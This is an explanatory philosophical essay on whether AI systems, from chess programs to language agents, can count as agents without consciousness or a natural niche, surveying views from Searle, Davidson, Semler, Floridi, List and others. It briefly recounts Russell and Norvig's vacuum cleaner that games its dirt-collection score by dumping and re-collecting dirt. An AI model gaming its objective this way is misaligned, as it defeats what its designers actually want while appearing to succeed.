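# Can an AI system be an agent without consciousness or a natural niche?

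## What does it mean to call an AI system an agent?

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, rather than one that things merely happen to. People are the standard example, and most of us would add dogs and crows. Engineers and journalists now also use the word for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, from chess programs and driverless cars to chatbots that write and run software. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems really act or only run procedures that people wrote for them, though much of this disagreement is about what "agent" means and only some of it is about the machines themselves.

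The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued to a wide public that AI systems are agents. In an interview with the magazine Noema, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he compared AI with the printing press and the atom bomb. People chose which books to print and which cities to bomb, but he argued that an AI system starts to make such choices itself. He made the same claim at Davos in January 2026, where he said that a knife is a tool because its owner decides what to do with it, and that AI is a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026).

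Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, had already answered an earlier statement of the claim in *AI is not an agent* (2025). She holds that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines currently do none of this. In her view, the person using the system is the one who acts, for their own purposes, and the system is an advanced instrument. Following the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she adds that calling machines agents gives power to the people who design and control them.

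The two apply very different standards. Harari's is low, since his knife needs only to settle an outcome that its owner did not settle, and a knife wired to a coin-tossing device would do that. Margaryan's is high because it includes self-reflection. A baby reaching for a rattle does not reflect on itself but is surely doing something. She also lists her marks of agency without arguing that an agent must have all of them.

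In *An Agent or a Tool?*, David Holtgrave offers a more careful defence of the view that AI systems are tools. He grants that one can describe an AI system as an agent, but asks what the description adds when a human agent is already involved. He imagines a painter who buys a painting robot. At first the results surprise her, but with practice she learns which commands produce which pictures. A bystander sees a robot making a painting, while the painter sees herself painting with an unusual brush. Holtgrave concludes that the robot looked like an agent only to someone who did not know how to use it. He thinks this holds even when chance is involved, since a person who throws dice does not share the throw with a second agent.

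The argument works well against the coin-tossing knife but is weaker as a general test. A conductor may know exactly how to get the sound she wants from an orchestra, yet the violinists are still agents. Being able to direct something skillfully does not show that it is inert, so we still have to look at the thing itself and say what would make it an agent.

### The engineer's agent and the philosopher's agent

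For the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is anything we can regard as using sensors to take in its surroundings and actuators, the parts that produce effects, to act on them. The definition appears in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors, and a piece of software may sense by receiving keystrokes and act by writing files.

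Russell and Norvig explain that an agent's behaviour can be described completely by a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. In *Intelligent agents*, lecture slides adapted from their book, Roli writes the function as f : P* → A, where P* is the set of possible histories of perception and A the set of actions. Russell and Norvig's toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. This rule fixes its behaviour for every possible history.

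This kind of rule, which a system uses to pick an action in each situation, is called a policy. People may write a policy by hand, or a system may learn one through training. A system's objective is the measure of success used to train it or to choose its actions. An objective may not match what the designers want. Suppose the designers of the vacuum cleaner want a clean floor but score it by the amount of dirt it picks up. Russell and Norvig point out that it can then get a perfect score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again.

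A thermostat is an agent by this definition because it registers the temperature and switches the heating on or off. Roli's slides list thermostats alongside humans and robots. Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, also includes the wind, gravity and a lamp. It distinguishes "purposive" agents, which prefer some states of the world to others and act to bring about the ones they prefer. The book treats purposiveness as a modelling assumption that may or may not suit the application.

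These textbook definitions do not imply that thermostats have projects. Russell and Norvig say that their notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. They note that one could describe a pocket calculator as choosing to display "4" after someone enters "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. So calling a product an "AI agent" in this sense does not settle the disagreement between Harari and Margaryan.

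Philosophers usually begin with people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception of agency comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action in terms of intentional action, and intentional action in terms of reasons. Suppose you turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar. You turned on the light intentionally, because you wanted to see and believed the switch would help. Alerting the burglar was unintentional, but it was still your action because it was the same event under another description. An event that is intentional under no description, such as a sneeze, is not an action.

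Anscombe's test for an intentional action is whether the agent is in a position to answer the question "Why?" from her own point of view. Davidson added that a desire and a belief together give the agent her reason, and that an action is something such states cause in the right way.

This account fits people well but is hard to apply to dogs, at least in Davidson's version, because he thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. Roskies's *Davidson on Believers* sets out his reasoning and rejects it. One argument, which the paper classes as minor, concerns a dog that chases a cat up a tree. Davidson claimed that beliefs have definite content and that only language makes content definite. We would say that the dog thinks the cat went up that tree, but nothing in its barking seems to settle whether it thinks of the tree as an oak or as the tallest thing in the garden.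 If the dog therefore has no beliefs, it has no reasons in Davidson's sense and so performs no intentional actions. On the standard conception, the dog is then not an agent, and its chase is closer to a reflex.

Davidson's main argument was that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and having that concept requires language. Roskies tries several readings of "concept of belief", from a full theory of other minds to a minimal grasp of an objective world. She argues that on each reading, used consistently, evidence from animals or young children shows that one of the premises is false. The argument looks sound only if the phrase changes meaning between premises. She also observes that Davidson would readily attribute beliefs to a person who never spoke, based on that person's behaviour, and that animals show plenty of similar behaviour.

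Her reply seems right, or at least it means that anyone who would exclude the dog has to argue for doing so. We can still keep the reasons-based account in the more modest form described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where it covers one important kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. Minimal agency is then the least a system must have to count as an agent, and it doesn't require reflection, language or moral responsibility. Moral agency is the much more demanding capacity to be bound by moral requirements and blamed for breaking them. A dog plausibly has minimal agency but not moral agency. Several of Margaryan's objections are about systems that would be our partners or equals, and an AI system could fail that standard and still be an agent in the way the dog is.

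### Can it act at all?

Hong Yu Wong, a philosopher at Tübingen, thinks that the debate about AI has mostly skipped a step. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) separates two problems. The problem of action is whether a given piece of behaviour is something the system did or something that merely happened to it. For example, you act when you raise your hand to greet a friend, but not when a magnetic pulse to your brain makes the same hand go up. The problem of agenthood is whether the system can act in the first place.

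Wong argues that philosophers have worked almost entirely on the problem of action because they took healthy adult humans as their subject, and nobody doubts that healthy adults can act. There is doubt about infants, insects and machines, so for them the problem of agenthood has to come first. We can distinguish an output that a computer produced through learning from one caused by a faulty circuit, much as we distinguish a kick from a knee jerk. But this does not show that the computer was *active* in producing the learned output, since we can also distinguish a washing machine's normal cycles from its malfunctions.

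Wong objects that Russell and Norvig assume AI systems are agents without defending the assumption. Given their remark about the calculator, they may not have meant it as a claim that needs defending. The objection is stronger against people who adopt the textbook's vocabulary and then draw conclusions about what machines want.

Wong describes two kinds of evidence for whether something is an agent. The first is architectural: whether the system contains mechanisms that known agents have, such as a faculty of reason or central control over the body's parts. The second is behavioural: whether the system's conduct makes sense only if we treat it as an agent. The best-known behavioural approach is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Considering only architecture invites prejudice against unfamiliar designs. People also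 attribute agency too readily on the basis of behaviour alone. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, for example, viewers attributed it to moving geometric shapes. Wong concludes that we need both kinds of evidence, and this seems especially true of machines built to produce humanlike text.

### Three systems

Three example machines make the argument easier to follow because they differ in how much of their policy people supplied.

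The simplest example is a hand-written chess program. Programmers write a formula that scores positions, with points for a queen or a safe king, and a search routine that looks several moves ahead. The program then plays the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent replies well. The programmers do not list the move it should play in every position.

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the leading example of a chess system that learned by self-play. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games, and it improved by playing against itself and adjusting to the results. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that it reached championship level and produced novel moves. People chose the objective of winning and the training method, but training produced the policy for choosing moves.

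The most recent of the three is the language agent, a large language model run in a loop with memory, tools and a task. The model is a neural network trained to continue text, usually with further training that rewards useful answers. Software called the harness gives the model the task and its earlier notes. The model then produces text, which may include a command to search the web or run a program. The harness carries out the command and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is done or someone stops it. Chai and Railton observe that people still mostly supply the end goal in systems like these, while the system works out sub-goals and plans.

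All three are agents by Russell and Norvig's definition, but so is the thermostat. On the reasons-based account, the language agent is the hardest to classify. When asked why it deleted a file, it will usually give a reason in fluent English, which neither AlphaZero nor a dog can do. But that reason may not be what actually led to the deletion, and fluency alone was never meant to satisfy Anscombe's question.

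### Consciousness and the niche

Some people would deny that any of the three machines is an agent, however well it plays or plans, because it feels nothing. Holtgrave quotes the musician Nick Cave, who dismissed a song ChatGPT had written in his style, arguing that songs come from suffering and algorithms do not feel. Cave was talking about art, but one might similarly argue that a being cannot really be trying to do anything if it has no wants and nothing matters to it.

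"Consciousness" can mean at least two things, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Access consciousness is having information available for reasoning, report and the control of behaviour. When you burn your finger, the feeling of pain is phenomenal consciousness, while access consciousness lets you mention the pain, remember it and avoid the stove. The two generally go together in people, but they might not in a machine. A language agent can use a stored note to plan its next step and can report what the note contains, but this leaves open whether it experiences anything.

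The other reason for excluding AI systems concerns life. A niche is the part of the world where a kind of organism lives and finds what it needs. An affordance is a possibility for action that surroundings offer to a particular creature or system. For example, a thin branch affords perching to a sparrow but not to a cow. Some philosophers and biologists hold that a system can have goals only if they arise from its need to keep itself going in such a setting. A chess program has no such need, since nothing bad happens to it even if it loses every game.

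An account of agency has to settle whether agency requires consciousness and whether it requires a natural niche. These questions are independent, since a theorist could require either one without the other. If agency requires phenomenal consciousness, a language agent is an agent only if it has experiences, and no accepted test can currently establish whether it does. If agency requires a natural niche, the hand-written program, AlphaZero and the language agent are not agents, and greater skill would not make them agents. If it requires neither, we still have to explain what any of these systems has that the thermostat lacks.

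## Does acting require consciousness?

The philosopher John Searle thought that acting requires consciousness, at least when the action needs a real motive. In a 2014 review of a book about the dangers of superintelligent computers, he wrote that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He granted that consciousness doesn't matter if a computer only has to fly planes or win at chess. But a machine that set out to destroy us would need a real desire to do so, which he thought required consciousness.

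Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes these remarks and replies that Searle has it backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. A computer that ran the world economy could do enormous harm without any malice. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* raises a different worry, that people already behave as though computers had beliefs and desires. Both may be right, but neither point settles whether Searle was wrong about agency, since something can be dangerous, or be treated as though it had beliefs and desires, without being an agent.

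Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or having experiences. Few people would deny that an agent needs something like access consciousness, since a system that could not use its information to guide its behaviour could hardly pursue anything.

### Borrowed meanings

Searle published his best-known argument about computers, the Chinese Room, in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers were then claiming that computers already understood some ordinary language. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to each other. People outside pass in questions and get back sensible answers, but the person in the room doesn't understand any of them. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their shape alone, so Searle concluded that running the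 right program cannot be enough for understanding. But he did think machines could think. Course notes from the MIT Open Learning Library quote his view that brains are machines that think, and that another machine with the same causal powers could too.

If the computer does not give its symbols their meaning, we do. In its teaching material, the Open University uses the example of the token "knife", which is just a pattern of bits inside the machine and which an outside human interpreter connects with knives. Searle later argued that even the bits depend on us. Preston, who criticises this argument, traces it to the definition of computation in terms of 0s and 1s. The argument is that physics describes voltages, not 0s and 1s, so somebody has to assign the digits to the voltages.

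A language agent might delete a file because its notes list the file as a duplicate. On the reasons-based account, the deletion is an action only if the system believes that the file is a duplicate and wants duplicates gone. If the word "duplicate" has meaning only for the people who read the notes, the belief seems to be theirs rather than the system's.

But the notes lead to a command that deletes the file, whether or not anyone reads or interprets them. Searle could answer that a landslide also removes things without an interpreter, and that we still need to show that the deletion was an action. Wong argues more modestly, against views on which artificial agency depends on human agency, that something can depend on people in this way and still act.

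Searle also needed a further argument to get from the Chinese Room to a conclusion about consciousness. Someone could accept that a program alone does not understand, but think that understanding requires a body, or senses that connect the program's symbols to things, rather than consciousness.

### Could an unconscious system have beliefs?

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, defended the Connection Principle, that an unconscious mental state must be able, in principle, to become conscious. It applies to states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires.

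Searle's reason was that we always think of a thing under some aspect. A thirsty man who has never heard of chemistry may want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same thing. Watching him reach for the glass does not tell us which he wants, and Searle held that facts about his neurons would not settle it either. When the man consciously thinks about the drink, it appears to him as water. An unconscious desire does not appear to him in any way, so it can be a desire for *water* only because it could become a conscious desire for water. Smith (1999), in *John Searle*, describes this as the view that unconscious states are mental only because they can produce conscious ones.

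If this is right, a system that can never be conscious has no beliefs or desires. Searle would have us explain its behaviour without appealing to unconscious rules. In an organism, a physical cause produces a useful pattern of behaviour, and no mental representation needs to come in between.

The argument resembles Davidson's about the dog and the oak, with consciousness in place of language. It allows dogs to have beliefs if they are conscious, but it raises the same question of why a belief must be so exact. If the dog can believe that the cat went up *that* tree without having any beliefs about oaks, perhaps a machine's record can be about a file without settling every question about the aspect under which it represents the file.

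*Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) defends the idea of mental processes that could never become conscious. It relies on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions. Roughly, a thing's proper function is the effect that explains why things of its kind have survived and been copied. Hearts make a thumping noise, for example, but they exist because they pump blood. Similarly, a state in a frog's brain might be about flies because states of that kind helped earlier frogs catch flies. On a theory like this, what a state is about depends on its history, and a state could have the right history without ever being able to become conscious.

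González Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the classificatory scheme of reality*, objects that the Connection Principle gives no coherent picture of unconscious mental states. One possible difficulty is explaining how such states cause actions. Suppose I walk past a shop because I believe it is closed, though I am thinking about something else. If that belief is mental only because it could cause a conscious thought, it is hard to see how it did anything *as a belief* while I was walking.

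Searle's principle therefore looks too strong. It requires that only consciousness could determine what a state is about, and Millikan's theory offers at least one possible alternative. That theory has its own critics, so it does not prove that unconscious systems have beliefs, but Searle cannot simply assume that they don't.

### Caring and the feeling of doing

Many people doubt that machines act for a simpler reason: they think machines do not care about anything. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, writes that the most powerful computer in the world does not want anything, any more than his table knows that it is holding up his computer. If nothing matters to a chess program, one might think that winning is not really its goal.

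The most detailed reply is Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025). Semler argues that wanting something is different from having a feeling about it. On a popular account inspired by Hume, a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. A lecturer may want a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, without feeling anything about the marker. Her further desire to share her knowledge need not come with a feeling either. She may feel fulfilled afterwards, but she does not feel that fulfilment while she is looking for the marker. Some theories define desire in terms of pleasure. Semler replies that if getting what we want *causes* pleasure, then the pleasure must be distinct from the wanting.

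A defender of the consciousness requirement can point out that the lecturer has feelings throughout the day. Her cool desire for a marker might count as a desire only because it serves other things she cares about. To test this, we need someone without such feelings. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, mention the "philosophical Vulcan", who is conscious but whose experiences never feel good or bad. If a Vulcan were repairing a spaceship, it would be strange to say that it was not doing anything. The case suggests that one can act without minding how things turn out, though it does not show that an agent could do without experience altogether, since the Vulcan is still conscious.

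Formosa and colleagues introduce the Vulcan while discussing moral patients, the beings to whom we can owe moral duties. They suggest that only conscious beings can be moral patients. The argument about caring seems to apply better to moral patients than to agents. If nothing can go well or badly for a chess program, we do not wrong it by switching it off, though it might still be trying to win.

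Another argument starts from the experience of acting. When you raise your arm, you feel that you are moving it, but if a magnetic pulse lifted it, you would feel like a spectator. The two movements could look identical to everyone else, so the feeling may seem to be part of what makes the first one an action. If so, a system without feelings could not act.

The feeling of acting is usually good evidence that we are acting, but we can act without it. People around a ouija board push the pointer themselves while sincerely feeling that it moves on its own. Semler also argues that an intention to raise one's arm has no feeling of its own, even if the arm feels heavy on the way up. A defender of the requirement could make the weaker claim that an agent must be *able* to have the feeling, even if some actions lack it. But the case for the requirement was that the feeling separates actions from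 mere happenings, and the ouija board example suggests that something else does that.

Physiologists have a possible way to distinguish actions from reflexes without referring to conscious experience. As Wong explains, they treat actions as flexible, goal-directed behaviour by the whole organism, controlled by its central nervous system, while reflexes are inflexible and controlled by more peripheral mechanisms.

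### Drivers, bacteria and boards of directors

Semler thinks there is a quick argument that action does not require consciousness, because we act unconsciously all the time. People often drive without being aware of each press of the brake or turn of the wheel. Practised typists and pianists are similar examples.

Searle's answer to the driving example was that a driver on "automatic pilot" is inattentive but still conscious of the road at the edges of awareness, and that a driver who really was unconscious of it would crash. This seems plausible, and in any case the driver is a conscious person who chose to make the trip.

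Semler's generalisation has a related problem. She argues that *some* beliefs, desires and intentions involve no experience, and concludes that we can imagine an entity that has only states like these. This doesn't follow, just as the fact that some banknotes are forgeries doesn't mean that all of them could be, since a forgery needs something genuine to imitate. One of her examples is a traveller whose belief that Switzerland is a country helps her plan a holiday in Zurich without crossing her mind. Searle could accept this, because the traveller could bring the belief to mind whenever she liked. Examples of automatic action show that we don't have to feel each action, which is compatible with the Connection Principle.

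Bacteria are a better test because they are probably never conscious. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims fairly straight for a second or so, tumbles, and then swims off in a random new direction. As it swims, its chemistry in effect compares the current concentration of a nutrient with that of a few seconds earlier. When the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so on average it travels further toward the nutrient than away from it. Formosa and colleagues say that bacteria behave purposefully without conscious awareness when they find nutrients and avoid harmful substances, and they treat this as the most basic form of agency.

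The philosopher Tyler Burge applied his account of what he called primitive agency to certain single-celled organisms. In a passage that Wong quotes, Burge grounds action in "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism". The behaviour must come from the individual's central capacities and not purely from one of its sub-systems. This extends the physiologists' distinction to creatures without a nervous system. A bacterium that swims up a gradient seems to qualify, because the cell moves as a unit in response to what it has detected. It does not act when a current carries it along or when a molecule leaks through its wall. Burge does not require primitive agents to have reasons, so we can apply his account without settling whether bacteria have beliefs.

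A defender of the consciousness requirement can say that the bacterium's swimming is all chemistry. Receptors respond to molecules, the flagella turn, and the resulting pattern helps the bacterium survive, which is the kind of explanation Searle recommended. On this view, the bacterium "looks for" food in the same sense that a sunflower "follows" the sun. This position is consistent, but it leaves out a useful distinction between swimming towards food and drifting towards it, where the difference lies in the bacterium. The defender might instead say that bacteria have some faint experience. But if swimming up a gradient is good evidence of experience, a robot's behaviour may be good evidence too.

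Chai and Railton similarly distinguish a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner from a grain of sand in a current and a speck of dust in a draught. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system, yet it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor itself on a reef. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and starts up to check for dust. The grain might follow the same path as the larva, and the speck the same path as the vacuum cleaner, but only the larva and the vacuum cleaner use outside information and their own resources to get something done.

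For Chai and Railton, agency is a matter of degree along seven dimensions:

- representing the environment, oneself and the available behaviours
- having goals and directing resources towards them
- estimating how valuable each available behaviour would be
- selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring them
- learning from the gap between what one expected and what happened
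- doing all this more or less independently

The list does not include consciousness, and it includes emotion only among the extra capacities of more sophisticated agents. The larva scores low overall and cannot plan, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent.

A company can sue a rival or open a factory, but few people think the company itself has experiences. Semler lists Christian List and Philip Pettit among philosophers who consider organised groups to be agents, and even moral agents, without considering them conscious.

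A company can decide something that most of its members would reject, so talk of what it decides is not just shorthand for what they decide. List and Pettit discuss examples of this kind at length. Suppose that a board of three will open a factory if and only if demand is growing and the site is safe. Ana believes both. Ben believes that demand is growing but the site is unsafe, and Carla believes that the site is safe but demand is falling. If the board votes on each question separately, it finds that demand is growing and that the site is safe, each by two to one. It therefore opens the factory, although two of its three members think it should not.

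Semler notes the obvious answer, that corporations have conscious members. Ana, Ben and Carla consciously cast their votes, and without them the board would do nothing. This is a good answer, and Semler does not rest her own case on groups, but it involves a concession. The board opened the factory on the basis of a combined judgment that only one member shared, so the defender now has to say that an agent can act without a conscious point of view *of its own*, provided that it has conscious parts. One may then ask why a language agent cannot act on the same terms, given that the people who instruct it are conscious. The natural reply is that the members are parts of the board whereas the users are outside the machine, which is true, but it is not obvious why so much should depend on this difference.

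### Floridi's lower standard

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a test for agency in 2004 that avoids questions about inner life. Formosa and colleagues explain its three criteria. An agent must be interactive, meaning it perceives and responds to its environment. It must be autonomous, meaning it can act without constant outside direction. It must also be adaptable, meaning it can change its behaviour because of what has happened to it.

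An ordinary thermostat fails this test because it never adapts. A thermostat that learns when the family gets up would pass, and so would the vacuum cleaner that learns the room. The test is stricter than Russell and Norvig's definition but still very easy to pass.

Critics think this definition is too generous, especially because Floridi and Sanders were defining *moral* agents. They wanted to include animals and even ecological, social and legal systems. Semler calls such accounts highly revisionary and says their supporters have to justify so broad a definition. This seems fair. A learning thermostat that let an old man freeze would have done harm, but calling it a moral agent would not help us understand what went wrong.

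The criteria are more promising as an account of minimal agency, but none of them requires a goal. A program could meet all three by changing the colours on a screen in response to passers-by, running unattended, and gradually altering its rule for changing the colours, all without having a goal. Formosa and colleagues add goal-directedness to the three criteria, and something like it is needed if an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal.

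By 2023 Floridi was describing AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that systems such as ChatGPT can get things done without understanding anything. This is close to a contradiction on the reasons-based account because, as Wong observes, acting for reasons takes some understanding. It is consistent with Burge's account, in which primitive agents do not need reasons.

The later view fits awkwardly with the earlier test. Formosa and colleagues say that large language models cannot learn from experience in real time, and a system that cannot learn is not adaptable. Floridi could reply that the model adapted during training. He could also point to language agents, whose stored notes change what they do next even if the underlying model stays the same.

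Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, on the grounds that designers fix the systems' objectives in advance and the systems have no body in a natural niche. They explicitly allow that an artificial agent could exist without being conscious. The biologist Johannes Jaeger is also sceptical about AI agency, and his objection concerns the difference between living things and algorithms. So even if we became certain that no computer has experiences, this would not settle the disagreement between sceptics like these and people who think that AI systems act.

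Formosa and colleagues do not leave consciousness out of their account entirely, since they also object that machine learning systems fail to engage with the world in a "first-person manner". Requiring this of a machine is puzzling if we do not require it of a bacterium.

### Moral agency

As Formosa and colleagues point out, we do not usually blame a bear for stealing food from campers, so being conscious is not enough for moral agency. Many philosophers still think consciousness is necessary.

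In 2009, Kenneth Himma set out what he called the standard view of moral agency. As Formosa and colleagues report it, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and choose freely. It must also understand moral concepts and know how to apply basic principles, such as that stealing is wrong. Himma thought both capacities depend on consciousness.

Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies", after the imaginary creatures in philosophy that behave just as we do but experience nothing. According to Semler, Véliz holds that algorithms lack autonomy and cannot respond to moral reasons because they are not sentient. On this view, responding to a moral reason involves feeling moved by it.

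These arguments bear only on moral agency. Himma asks what makes blame appropriate, and Véliz asks what it takes to respond to moral reasons. A crow that bends a wire to reach food is acting, whether or not it can be blamed or can respond to moral reasons. Someone could accept both arguments and still hold that a chess program or a language agent acts.

Semler, whose thesis Véliz co-supervised, holds that even moral agency doesn't require consciousness. She identifies the relevant capacities as action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and argues that none of them requires consciousness.

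Semler points out that someone who has never lost a loved one can still have the concept of grief. The philosopher Rodogno argued that we cannot fully grasp moral wrongness without moral emotions, much as a blind person with a device for detecting light frequencies could not fully grasp the concept of red. Semler thinks this standard is too demanding, because the blind person can learn that blue makes people feel calm, and even why, without ever seeing it.

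On moral reasons, Semler imagines a person who is dividing money between two others and would change the division on learning that one had stolen from the other. If we discovered that no feelings had influenced the person's decisions, Semler says, we would not conclude that the person had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also mislead us about what is right, and people sometimes do the right thing even when all their feelings oppose it.

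This is persuasive about responsiveness, but the claim about moral understanding is harder to accept. Semler argues that a person who has never been a refugee can understand that being one matters morally. She adds that this understanding cannot come from extrapolating from our own feelings, because having been sad does not enable anyone to understand depression. Her examples show that we can understand suffering we have not undergone, and that a little suffering of our own helps only slightly. But people who have never been refugees have still been frightened and homesick, so the examples do not show that a being which had never suffered *at all* could understand why suffering is bad.

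Semler agrees that consciousness matters to moral life in other ways. Guilt makes people more trustworthy, retributive punishment makes sense only if the offender can feel it, and real friendship may require feelings on both sides. A moral agent without consciousness would be a peculiar member of the community, because we might have to hold it to its duties without being able to punish or befriend it.

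Semler's conclusion also does not directly support the view that existing AI systems are agents. Elsewhere in the thesis, she argues that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and therefore cannot act intentionally. In her view, they are not moral agents because they fail this first requirement, not because they lack feeling.

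## What separates an agent from a preprogrammed procedure?

Someone who doesn't think agents must be conscious may still deny that computers act, arguing that they only do what their programmers told them to do. Ada Lovelace gave the best-known statement of this view in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

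Her claim is narrower than it sounds. In an earlier note she pointed out that the engine can solve a formula nobody has worked out, as long as we know which operations to carry out. She also expected the engine to be able to change its processes partway through a calculation if a specified contingency arose. So she thought its makers had to supply the method, but didn't have to know every result or even the exact order of the steps.

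Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the machines she knew gave her no reason to expect originality, but that this did not rule it out in later ones. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed a teacher had planted. He reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not bothered to calculate what they would do. The point about surprise is weak, since the weather surprises us too. The point about teaching is better because it casts doubt on whether people would pass Lovelace's test.

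By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that played checkers by scoring positions on features such as the number of pieces each side had left. The program adjusted the weight of each feature by playing against another version of itself, and after some hours it played better than Samuel did. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed the program in the journal *Science*. He argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them dangerous as well as effective.

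Samuel disagreed in the same journal a few months later. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He added that a program might one day rewrite those rules, but only after someone had told it how.

The two men agreed on what the program did. Samuel had not chosen its final weights and could not have beaten it with his own knowledge of checkers. But he had written the procedure that produced the weights, and he thought this made the results his. We could say something similar about a child, whose genes and upbringing produced whatever she now uses to revise her opinions. Samuel anticipated this objection, and said that anyone who credited machines with a will must either believe in magic or think that human action is as mechanical as a machine's. Many philosophers would accept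 that human action is mechanical in the relevant sense and deny that this makes the will an illusion.

Living things can also seem preprogrammed. The standard example is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and checks again. According to the story, which Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made famous, she will do this as often as the experimenter moves the cricket, so the check that looked prudent is just part of a fixed routine.

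The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story in a 2013 article and found it unreliable. It goes back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who saw a wasp repeat the check about forty times. But Fabre also saw wasps drag the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions, and later observers got mixed results. The story is still useful as a description of a possible creature. It suggests that we can test whether something is running a fixed routine by changing its circumstances and seeing if its behavior changes.

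### Four meanings of "preprogrammed"

The word "preprogrammed" can refer to fixed responses, a fixed learning rule, a fixed objective or determinism. An argument that starts from one of these senses often ends with a conclusion about another.

A system has fixed responses if its maker settled in advance what it will do in each situation. A recorded telephone menu is a preprogrammed procedure in this strict sense. The hand-written chess program is a less clear case, because its programmers' formula and search routine settle its reply to every position, but the programmers usually don't know what that reply will be. People have some fixed responses too, such as blinking when something flies at the eye, and we don't normally count these as actions. So this sense of "preprogrammed" does mark a real difference, and most human behaviour is not preprogrammed in this sense.

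Samuel's program changed its weights as it played, so its responses were not fixed. The learning rule, the procedure for changing those weights, stayed the same. If a fixed learning rule were enough to disqualify a system as an agent, it would also disqualify humans, because nobody chooses how practice strengthens the connections in their brain. We can learn better ways to study, but we learn them with a brain whose basic ways of changing we did not design.

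Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that learning is what makes behaviour the agent's own. An agent needs control over what it does, which on his account means that the mechanism behind the behaviour belongs to the agent, and he thinks agents can acquire such a mechanism only by learning. His example is a small program that defends positions along a line. An attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the program has to reach the attacked position in time to block the attack. At first the arrows mean nothing to the program. It picks moves by following random links through a network, and a learning rule strengthens the links that led to successful blocks. The programmers wrote this rule, but what a left arrow came to mean depended on what the attacker did.

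This answers Samuel well, because it shows how a designer can write a learning rule and still leave something for the system to settle. But Räz also claims that nothing can be an agent *without* learning, which is harder to accept. He says we were not agents at birth. A bacterium does not learn to swim towards food, yet its swimming seemed to be a simple case of acting. Copying is also a problem for his claim, because a copy of the trained defender on a second computer would play just as well without having learned anything itself. Räz could say that the copy inherits the first program's history, but then it is less clear why a foal could not inherit the ability to walk from its ancestors.

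A fixed objective is a measure of success that somebody else chose. Samuel made winning his program's goal, and the program could not change it. People also start with preferences they did not choose, such as disliking pain and enjoying sugar, and most of our later goals developed from preferences like these. This similarity does not settle whether a goal that came from outside can become the system's own.

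Lastly, "preprogrammed" may mean deterministic. A process is deterministic if its exact state at one moment, together with the laws or rules that govern it, allows only one next state. A computer program is usually deterministic if we count as part of its state the seed of its random-number generator, which is the starting value from which the generator computes its numbers. Human brains may be deterministic too. If they are, and determinism rules out agency, then humans are not agents.

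### Determinism and predictability

Christian List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a deterministic machine could have free will. Free will is a stronger notion than minimal agency, so if determinism is compatible with free will, it is also compatible with minimal agency.

List sets three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals based on states like beliefs and desires. It must have alternatives to choose from. And those states must make the difference to what it does, so that it would have acted otherwise without them. Determinism seems to threaten the second condition, since only one thing can happen next at any point in a deterministic system.

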